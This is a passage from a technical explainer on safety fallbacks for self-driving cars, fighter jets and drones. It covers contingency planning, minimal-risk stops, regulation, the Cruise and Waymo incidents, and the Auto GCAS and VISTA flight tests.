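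Pek also tested the check on the recorded Munich scenes with three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. That planner triggered the fallback far more often than the other two, with braking of up to 6 m/s², but the car still got safely through a left turn across oncoming traffic, stopping for less than two seconds. TUM's own account of the work, *The accident preventers* (2020), quotes Althoff as saying the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

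### A learned driver and 31 passengers

Pek describes an agent that learned by trial and error when to change lanes on a simulated three-lane motorway. It could choose only actions that kept the car in the invariably safe set. In ten test runs of about 500 s each, among about 50 other vehicles, it never crashed and averaged 17.3 m/s against a target of 19.5 m/s. With the restriction switched off, the same agent crashed in nine of the ten runs, after 193 s on average.

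The comparison slightly overstates the filter's benefit, because an agent trained without the filter would presumably have crashed less often when driving without it. This agent had learned with the filter in place, so it had never needed to learn to avoid collisions. Pek counts this as an advantage because training goes faster, but it also makes the car depend entirely on the filter.

Pek also reports a driving-simulator study in which 31 people steered while an adaptive cruise control handled the speed. They faced five dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in or the end of a traffic jam, each with and without the fallback check. People felt significantly safer with the check in four of the five and more comfortable in three. Some of the difference probably comes from extra information, because the checked version was warned of cars cutting in, while the ordinary cruise control was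 not and considered only the car ahead.

### Two plans that share a first move

Fail-safe planning does not change the nominal plan until the last possible moment, whereas a human driver on a street where children are playing moves out or slows down a little before anything has happened. *Contingency model predictive control* gives a car similar caution by repeatedly optimising two plans at once, a nominal one and one for a specific emergency, and requiring both to begin with the same command.

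Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, write the problem as

$$\min \sum_{k=0}^{N} \Big[(1-P)\,j(x^n_k,u^n_k) + P\,j(x^c_k,u^c_k)\Big]$$

subject to

$$u^n_0 = u^c_0, \qquad x^n_{k+1} = f^n(x^n_k,u^n_k), \qquad x^c_{k+1} = f^c(x^c_k,u^c_k), \qquad g^n \le 0, \qquad g^c \le 0$$

The superscript n marks the nominal plan and c the contingency plan. Both start from the car's present state. The function j is the cost of a step, f is the model of the car, and g represents the limits, such as road edges and obstacles. The two plans may use different models (dry road for the nominal plan, ice for the contingency plan) or different obstacles (a child only in the contingency plan). P is the probability the designer assigns to the emergency.

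The car carries out the first command, which is the same in both plans, and then solves the whole problem again, so it never has to choose between them.

Suppose a car is ten time steps short of a gap between parked vans, and a child may run out of it. The child stands 1 m outside the car's path, moves 25 cm per step and will go at most 1 m into the path. The car can only steer, each command shifts it sideways by u metres, and the cost of a step is u². (Alsterda and Gerdes use the same arithmetic for a barrier that may spring up.) If the child started now, the car would have to be 1 m further left on arrival. The contingency plan spreads what is left after the first command evenly over the other nine steps, and the nominal plan needs no further steering, so the total cost is

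$$(1-P)\,u_0^2 + P\left[u_0^2 + \frac{(1-u_0)^2}{9}\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_0 = \frac{P}{9+P}$$

With P = 1, the car moves 10 cm left in the first step, as if the child were certain to come. With P = 0.1, it moves about 1 cm. With P = 0, it drives straight on but makes sure it can still swerve.

If the road is icy, the car can shift at most 10 cm per step. The contingency plan then needs all ten steps at full lock to shift the car the required metre, so the first command must be 10 cm whatever the value of P. The same is true of the next two commands. After the third step the car is 30 cm to the left, and the child, if still standing there, could get only 75 cm into the path in the remaining time. From then on, the car no longer has to move to keep the contingency plan feasible. P therefore sets how early and how gently the car prepares, while the limits ensure that it prepares at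 all. Alsterda and Gerdes stress that safety does not depend on getting P right, which is useful because nobody knows the probability that a particular child will run into the road.

### The icy turn

Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, tested an earlier version on a Volkswagen GTI turning left at 5 m/s on snow. The nominal plan assumed a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the contingency plan assumed 0.10, as on polished ice. The tightest turn a car can hold has a radius of v²/(μg), which at 5 m/s is about 10 m on the snow and 25 m on the ice.

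On ice, a car with an ordinary predictive controller followed the middle of the lane, slid off the road and regained control only on the snow beyond. With the contingency plan, the car swung wide, turned in early and overshot the edge of the road by 20 cm. It also swung wide on snow without ice, which turned out to be unnecessary. Solving for both plans took 11 ms on average and at most 16 ms, compared with an average of 4.5 ms for one plan.

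Alsterda and colleagues' controller let the car go twenty centimetres over the road edge. To make sure that the optimiser always returned a solution, they allowed it to break the limits for a penalty, which was ten times higher for the road edge than for the limits that keep the car from skidding. Their simplified tyre model also overestimated the grip on ice. The controller could only steer, although they point out that slowing down might have been the simplest solution.

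Unlike a fail-safe plan, the contingency plan does not have to end in a state that stays safe afterwards. It only has to avoid the hazard until the end of its horizon, which is twelve seconds in the GTI. It also covers only the emergencies that a person or perception system has identified, so preparing for ice does not necessarily prepare the car for a child in the road.

### Before or after the event

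*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts such methods by the information the car has when it acts. *Reactive* methods step in once the car has observed the emergency or reliably inferred it. *Proactive* methods plan for several possible futures before it is clear which one will happen. Contingency model predictive control is proactive. Fail-safe planning is harder to place. The computer prepares the fallback in advance and against many futures, but the car's behaviour changes only when a new check fails, and in that respect the method is closer to the reactive group.

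In the loosest form of proactive planning, the plans share only their first command. The review also describes versions in which the plans stay identical for longer, up to a chosen branching time, because a car often needs a second or more to detect whether the driver alongside is cutting in. A later branching time models that delay more realistically and makes the car more cautious.

Some systems treat a driver as committed to cutting in once the estimated probability passes a threshold, and then react. Zheng and colleagues use 95% as an example. Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, a car that acts at exactly that threshold will be wrong about one time in twenty, so the fallback also has to work when the driver has not committed to cutting in.

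According to the review, designers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively and increasingly handle other people's behaviour proactively. This makes sense, because a dead sensor is usually easier to detect than another driver's indecision. The review recommends combining the two approaches, with a proactive planner that rarely gets the car into trouble, backed by a reactive filter. It also finds that formal guarantees mostly concern physical hazards. For scenes that the software misinterprets, or that are unlike its training data, the evidence is mainly empirical.

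### When the computer fails

A stored fallback also protects against faults inside the car. In Pek's design, the planner saves each verified trajectory in redundant memory, and the car's controller executes the one stored there. If the planning computer crashes, the car follows the last stored trajectory to its end, without having to detect the failure or decide to switch. The prediction already covers every lawful movement of other road users during the manoeuvre, so the car can finish it without its cameras, as long as everyone obeys the traffic rules.

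Pek concludes that the safety layer does not need highly redundant computers. This holds if a computer stops producing output, but one that keeps running and writes wrong trajectories into the memory is more dangerous. In the test car, a separate control unit checked that each trajectory stayed within the car's physical limits. This check would stop an impossible manoeuvre, but not a drivable one that leads into a wall. Later in the thesis, Pek does ask for redundant hardware and formally verified code to reach the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard, which he gives as fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

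The memory, controller, brakes and steering must also survive the same fault, so they need a power supply that does not fail with the main computer. The car also has to know where it is. If it loses its cameras and navigates by wheel and motion sensors alone, a heading error of one degree puts it 0.7 m off course after 40 m, which is all the room the BMW had on either side in its lane.

Pek allows a fallback manoeuvre to end with the car following another at a safe distance under verified cruise control. This works if the planner has failed, but not if the forward sensors have, because the cruise control needs them to track the car ahead. A fallback meant to cover sensor faults therefore has to end at a standstill.

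The late switch is a drawback here too. In the foam-car run, the fallback began 7 s into the plan, so if the computer had failed at the start, the car would have driven on for 7 s, accelerating, before it braked. A designer could store a second trajectory that stops sooner, for the controller to use when updates cease. This second trajectory would need the same check as the first.

Suppose the main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the backup equipment fails equally often, and a stop takes ten seconds. If the faults are independent and the backup was working when the stop began, both fail during the same stop about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, far below the target. But if one main-computer fault in a hundred also disables the backup, for example through a shared fuse, both fail about 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a hundred times the target. Making the backup itself more reliable would hardly lower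 that rate, because nearly all of it comes from the shared parts.

### Several systems in one car

Carmakers and their suppliers divide the work between software components in similar ways. In the software that NVIDIA supplies to Mercedes-Benz, a learned driving stack runs beside a rule-based safety stack. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses three parts: a primary system that proposes a plan, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback whose plan the car follows if the guardian rejects the first one. The guardian decides whether to switch and doesn't need to be able to drive.

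With a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, a single mistake should not cause a crash. Either the primary system must err and the guardian miss it, or the guardian must wrongly reject the primary system's plan and the fallback then err. If each part makes one serious mistake in 10,000 situations, independently of the others, the car goes wrong in about two situations out of 100 million. But if all three rely on the same camera and it does not detect a child, the primary system will propose driving on, the guardian will approve, and the fallback would have done the same.

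## What counts as a safe stop on a public road

A driverless car's fallback manoeuvre normally ends with the car standing still. The planners in the previous section can show that the car reaches its stopping place without causing a collision, but that doesn't make the place acceptable, because a stationary car can still block a fire engine or get hit from behind.

### The industry's definitions

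Regulators take much of their vocabulary from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s April 2026 rules cite its 2021 edition and use its terms. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the *minimal risk condition* as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

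The *fallback* is the response when a system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. It can be a person taking the wheel and driving on. At level 3 of the standard's automation scale, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to do this. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

To count as a minimal risk condition, a stop only has to make a crash less likely. The definition leaves out every other kind of harm, so a car that blocks an ambulance can meet it. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the condition need not be safe, since it is only the least risky state available at the time. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, though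 it may reach a minimal risk condition by luck.

### Five ways to stop

Suppose something fails in a driverless car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the motorway lane next to the hard shoulder. The next exit is 3 km away, and the depot is 10 km away through a city. The table lists the car's options from easiest to hardest.

| Option | What must still work | Time and distance | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
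| Brake hard in lane (6 m/s²) | Brakes, enough steering to stay in lane | 5 s, 75 m | The driver behind gets almost no warning |
| Stop gently in lane (2 m/s²) | Also lane detection and forward sensing | 15 s, 225 m | The car stands in fast traffic |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Also sensing to the side, and a clear shoulder | about 20 s, 375 m | Something may already be parked there |
| Leave at the next exit, at 20 m/s | Nearly everything | 2.5 minutes, 3 km | A slow car among fast ones |
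| Drive to the depot | Everything | about 20 minutes, 10 km | All the ordinary risks of driving, with a damaged car |

Even hard braking needs a working computer to command it. In October 2021 a test car of the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators found that rounding errors had shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds earlier, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A separate controller with a stored trajectory, as in Pek's design, is meant to handle this kind of failure.

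The danger of stopping in a lane depends mostly on the speed of the traffic behind. Suppose a car loses power and stands unlit on a motorway at night. A driver approaching at 30 m/s with dipped headlights may first see it from about 60 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver covers 45 m before braking and hits the car at about 27 m/s. On a city street at 13 m/s, the same driver needs 34 m to stop and avoids the collision.

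Sudden braking creates the same danger before the car has stopped. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the California DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites. That figure doesn't show how many followed an unnecessary stop. But in 2023, federal regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

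A hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, but it isn't always available. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), a study of a driverless vehicle for motorway maintenance, estimates that such a vehicle meets an obstacle on the shoulder about once a week. Kröger and Brettin add that a fleet may need to stop more cars than the shoulder can hold.

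Longer manoeuvres also leave more time for a second fault. If the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about 1 in 1.8 million on the way to the shoulder and about 1 in 30,000 on the way to the depot. It is therefore usually worth driving to the shoulder, but worth driving to the depot only if the car is nearly intact.

A car that has already stopped in a lane can sometimes move to the shoulder under remote supervision. Kröger and Brettin warn that the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and drivers used to the stationary car may be confused when it moves.

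### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It has applied since January 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The original version required the car to stay in its lane during the manoeuvre, but the amended one also permits lane changes.

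The system must keep driving for ten seconds after it detects a problem. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in that time and another 163 m while it brakes. Continuing to drive is easy when the problem is the approaching end of the motorway, but hard when it is a failing sensor.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The new regulation, No. 185, covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries, and the final amendments that month changed its fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

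Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Member countries have six months to object after the UN formally notifies them, so the regulation could take effect in the last days of December at the earliest. It will then apply in every member country that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to show through a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than relying on a prescribed manoeuvre (summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

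Kröger and Brettin explain that under EU law a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The industry standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for a car whose fault persists and which somebody has to remove from the road.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure, but does not prescribe where it must stop. The description must cover how the car moves a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable", and the systems that keep it going until it reaches a place where it can stop. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official's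 message, direct their fleet to leave or avoid an area.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi's software classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while the woman was pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

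Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Exponent also found that a side camera had shown the woman's lower legs throughout, and that the software had briefly detected them but never tracked them.

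The sensing was therefore at fault, in that the cameras recorded the woman but the software did not keep track of her. The car was already stationary and did not need to move, although the roadside would have been a reasonable place to stop after an ordinary side impact. The drones of Agrawal and colleagues treat unseen space as blocked, and the same rule would have kept the robotaxi still, because it had not located what it had just hit.

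Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. With the new software, they remain stationary in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023). This remedy changes the manoeuvre and does not depend on better perception, but a car that stays put after a minor collision on a fast road may get hit again.

The larger consequences for Cruise came from what it told regulators. A law firm's review published by Cruise found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the pullover in meetings the next day but had not pointed out the dragging. The review did not establish an intention to mislead. California revoked Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back. Cruise settled with the woman for $8 million to $12 million, according to the AI Incident Database. Its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service.

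### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

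The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car could also ask Waymo's staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company's view that the failed lights were the main cause of the gridlock.

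Even a small excess of requests can cause long waits. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had no connection.

The cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive (California State Assembly). Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. and had the fleet back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In the meantime, it told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

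The safe state was at fault here, because a stop that ends only when a remote person answers is tolerable for one car but not for hundreds at once. The switch also contributed, because cars stopped to ask permission at junctions they could probably have crossed on their own. Sensing seems to have played little part, since the cars recognised the dark signals. The event that made the cars need help also overloaded the remote staff they relied on.

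Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross such junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive). It also promised better emergency procedures and training for emergency crews. The company said it had set up the confirmation process when its fleet was small and was now adapting it to the fleet's current size (LexisNexis, 2025). Cars that request confirmation less often will block fewer junctions, but when they don't request it, nobody will be there to catch a wrong decision to cross. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, warned that the same failure during an earthquake would have been a problem. He and the engineer Missy Cummings want operators to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

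### How often driverless cars stop in traffic

There is no official rate for how often autonomous vehicles stop in traffic lanes on ordinary days. Until 2026 the California DMV learned of such stops only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority said that stopped vehicles had blocked lanes for minutes to hours, and that the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total. Activists caused some stops in 2023 by placing traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets.

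The 2026 rules require companies to report every *vehicle immobilization* monthly, starting 120 days after the rules took effect. Each report must state how long the car stood, how it was moved, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency vehicles. But the term covers only a car in an active lane that cannot continue and that a person has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for eight minutes, receives an answer and drives on does not count. The State Assembly gives the power cut as an example of immobilization, but notes that the cars completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops would probably not appear in the new statistics. A count of all stops longer than two minutes would be more useful.

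The one day with good data was unusual. That day there were about 1.6 long stops for every Waymo car in the city, and one for every four or five dark traffic signals the cars crossed.

### Is a stopped car safe for all future time?

A backup set must remain safe at every future time. Stopping helps because a car at rest cannot run into anything, but whether the car stays safe depends on other road users.

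Suppose the car stands in a motorway lane, a vehicle approaches every 2.4 seconds, and each has a one in 100,000 chance p of hitting it. After n vehicles, the chance of a collision is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

This gives 0.25% after ten minutes (250 vehicles), 1.5% after an hour and about 30% after a day. For any p above zero, P approaches one over time, so a stop in a live lane is safe for all time only if p is exactly zero. Pek's legal safety in effect assumes that p is zero.

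That assumption covers collisions but not obstruction. If the safe set also excludes blocking an emergency vehicle, a car parked across the exit of a fire station is safe only until a fire engine needs to leave. Zheng and colleagues describe such changes as switches between *modes*, each with its own safe set, and define their invariant sets only for a fixed mode. The parked car is in an invariant set for the "no emergency" mode, but it leaves the safe set when the mode changes, even though it hasn't moved.

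A designer could mark fire station exits, junctions and rail tracks on the map as places where no fallback may end. This works for fixed hazards, but an ambulance may need to pass almost anywhere. Alternatively, the backup controller could include moving aside, but this requires a car that can still drive. If the car stopped because its computer failed, only a person can move it. That person becomes part of the backup controller, and the guarantee depends on phone networks and staffing.

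A stop in traffic is therefore better understood as safe for a limited time, like the end states that Frazzoli and colleagues check for only the next τ seconds. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges a minimal risk condition by how often cars enter it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. As a rough formula, the risk per hour of driving is

$$\text{risk} = f \cdot r \cdot T$$

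where f is the number of stops per hour of driving, r the risk per minute of standing there, and T the average number of minutes until the car moves or somebody removes it. Cutting the wait from 50 minutes to 5 reduces the risk as much as making the car stop a tenth as often. For a large fleet, T also grows with the number of cars that need help at once.

Sometimes no acceptable stop exists. Kröger and Brettin describe an operator who must choose between leaving a car in a dangerous place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest that a car should not drive where its fallback would end in such a position, even if it can otherwise handle the road. This extends gatekeeper's rule for candidate trajectories to the choice of route. Driverless cars would then be barred from some tunnels and bridges that have no shoulder.

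California's regulators can now impose such limits themselves by restricting the types of road on which a company may operate. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after a series of incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

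## Fallback manoeuvres in aircraft and drones

Fighter jets had automatic fallback manoeuvres in routine service years before robotaxis did. Since 2014, some of the US Air Force's F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When the jet is about to hit the ground, the software takes control from the pilot, pulls up and then returns control.

### Pulling up at the last moment

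Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS (2024), the US military's news service. The pilot may be disoriented, staring at a target, or unconscious after a hard turn drains blood from the brain. The blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet descending at 200 m/s would lose 5.4 km in those 27 seconds.

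Auto GCAS continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls 5 g until it is clear of the terrain (Thuloweit, *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The prediction has to include the recovery, because a jet whose present course is about to meet the ground is already too low to pull out. Like shielding, Auto GCAS starts the fallback when waiting any longer would make it fail.

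The height at which the recovery must start depends on the speed V and the dive angle γ. Suppose the jet needs t_r seconds to roll upright and build up the load factor n, and holds its speed and dive angle while it does so. The recovery then costs a height of

$$\Delta h = V\,t_r \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

The second term is the height lost in the pull-up, as the flight path bends upwards at g(n − cos γ)/V radians per second. At 250 m/s, with two seconds for the roll and a 5 g pull, the jet loses in total about 110 m from a 10° dive, 460 m from a 30° dive and 1,180 m from a 60° dive. An alarm at a fixed height of 460 m would go off constantly on low-level missions and come far too late in a steep dive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS was new in using the calculated time to impact.

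Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The designers had good reason to put avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions. Pilots can override the system, and checking that it is on is part of their pre-take-off checklist, so they would soon switch it off if it disrupted mock dogfights. By the autumn of 2010, test crews had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures.

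The programme nearly ended before that, when the Air Force halted it in the 1990s on the basis of accident data that did not take flying hours into account. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, discovered the omission in 2003. When he included flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

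### Counting the pilots saved

In January 2020, an F-16 pilot over Nevada passed out at 15,800 feet (4.8 km), and the software took over about 2,600 feet (800 m) above the ground. In July, another pilot passed out at 17,000 feet, and the software took over at about 4,000 feet. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* quotes the Air Force Safety Center as saying that both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but would have been too late to save themselves without the software.

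In its latest count, from April 2022, the Air Force credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist still gave the same figures in November 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The F-16 figures probably differ only because the organisations updated them at different times.

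Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three claimed F-22 saves. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the software. In the 2016 case, the software only sounded an alarm, at 1,540 feet above the sea, and the pilot pulled up. The Safety Center counts it as a save because the pilot was disoriented and probably would have kept descending. Lockheed Martin could not run its usual analysis because the F-22 had recorded too little data.

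According to Airman Magazine, when Auto GCAS had saved four pilots, the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16s. The manufacturer's count of lives saved has already passed 10, but its count of aircraft saved has not yet passed 14. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies into the ground. Testing that figure would require a list of jets that crashed despite having the system, which the counts of saves do not include.

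### What the pull-up leaves uncovered

AFRL notes that Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. It cannot account for a new mast or crane that is missing from the map, or for other aircraft. A separate system is designed to avoid mid-air collisions, and the developers have combined it with Auto GCAS for testing.

The F-22's software does not compare the jet's path with the terrain. Instead, the pilot sets a minimum altitude before flying, and the software treats that as the ground. This works over the sea, but in the mountains a minimum high enough to clear the highest peak also keeps the jet out of the valleys. One of the disputed events gives a rough check on the formula above. The jet was diving at 42° and about 800 mph (358 m/s) when the software took over at 4,520 feet, and it came within 1,730 feet of the water. It lost 850 m of altitude, while the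 formula gives 810 m for the pull-up alone, assuming the F-22 also pulls 5 g.

A pull-up also needs speed, because the available lift grows with the square of the speed. A jet that can just reach 5 g at 200 m/s can reach only about 2.8 g at 150 m/s. Adding thrust would help, but the US Navy's comparable system for its older F/A-18s cannot add it because those jets have manual throttles. That system warns the pilot first and acts only if the pilot does not. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights with 177 test points between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen of the flights, over flat desert and over mountains, were only to check for false alarms. The Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and automatic throttles may be possible on those jets.

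The recovery manoeuvre is always a climb straight ahead. In a narrow valley, the software may pull the aircraft up while the pilot still has room to make a planned turn before the rock face, because it tests only whether the aircraft can climb over it.

In backup-controller terms, Auto GCAS has no proper backup set. Once the jet is clear of the ground, the software returns control to the pilot, who may still be unconscious. If the jet then drops into another dive, the software has to recover it again. Repeated recovery is good enough for a blackout, which ends within half a minute, but not for a stroke.

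### Attacking the limits in an F-16

Auto GCAS takes over completely or not at all. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary and colleagues tested a gradual alternative, which blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup controller. They used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 on which the Air Force tests control software. It made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points, and the pilot was told to deliberately push against the limits.

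The fallback was a level 180° turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. It turns the jet away from a geofence and keeps it within the altitude limits. The backup set consists of the states in which the turn is complete. This is sound for a single straight fence, because a jet flying directly away from the fence never comes back. In a closed area, the jet would reach the opposite fence, so the fallback would have to end in a loiter circle instead.

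In the altitude test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a range of about 1.2 km. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and pushed against the upper limit, then the lower one. The jet stayed within the limits, and the weight on the backup controller never reached one, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the weight dropped quickly.

Near the floor, the jet oscillated gently up and down, which blending can cause close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by giving the backup controller more weight or a more aggressive manoeuvre, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority there. The filter also intervened rather far from the floor, which kept the jet out of some usable airspace.

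In the geofence tests, the pilot flew straight at the fence. The filter banked the jet until it flew parallel to the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the fence but could not. In a harder test that combined the fence, a floor and a load limit, the filter held a bank of 75°. A level turn at that angle needs 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, and the limit was 4 g, so the jet was turning about as tightly as the limit allowed in level flight.

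Only the load factor went outside its limits, which were 0.2 and 4 g. The filter enforced them by capping the command, but the measured load factor overshot by fractions of a g because the model treats the response to a command as a simple lag, and the real control surfaces respond in a more complicated way. A small margin on the command would probably have prevented this. The team counts all 14 test points as successes, which is fair for altitude and position but generous for the load factor.

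The model also treats the jet as a point, ignores wind and leaves out changes in airspeed. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which the model could not predict. The team suggests that future versions limit pitch and the wings' angle to the airflow. The proof covers only the model, but the flights are evidence that the real jet is close enough to it, at least at these heights and speeds.

All five flights had a human pilot and no second aircraft, although the paper also presents the filter as a supervisor for artificial pilots. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, by Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), combines geofencing with avoiding other aircraft, but only in simulation and without hard limits on the controls. The VISTA flights also didn't compare blending with a full switch, so they don't show how much the pilots gained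 from blending. The VISTA paper's lead author, Andrew Singletary, is chief executive of 3Laws, a company he co-founded to sell this kind of safety software for robots.

### A racing drone and a virtual wall

The same kind of filter had already worked on much smaller aircraft. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, used it to keep a remotely piloted racing quadrotor inside an invisible box. The fallback is again to stop and, near a wall of the box, to move back inside. Without the move back inside, the drone would stop at the wall, where the filter follows only the backup controller's commands, and the pilot could not fly it away.

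In the main test, the pilot flew at 104 km/h (29 m/s) towards a wall 40 m from the start. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall and stopped 1.7 m short of it, although the pilot kept pushing forward. Stopping in 13.3 m requires a deceleration of about 31 m/s², more than 3 g, and the drone tilted by almost 90° to brake that hard. A car braking at 6 m/s² from the same speed would need 70 m.

At such speeds the ordinary blending formula works badly. If the weight depends only on the distance left, a setting that brakes smoothly at 100 km/h keeps the drone far from the wall at walking pace. The team therefore divided the margin by the speed towards the wall, which gives roughly a time to impact, the quantity Auto GCAS also relies on.

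In the second test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h and came to a hover 1.8 m above the ground. In the simulation of this test, without air resistance, the top speed was 70 km/h, which a falling object reaches after 19 m, so the filter must have begun to slow the drone about 50 m above the ground. A switching filter would have let the drone fall further and then braked harder.

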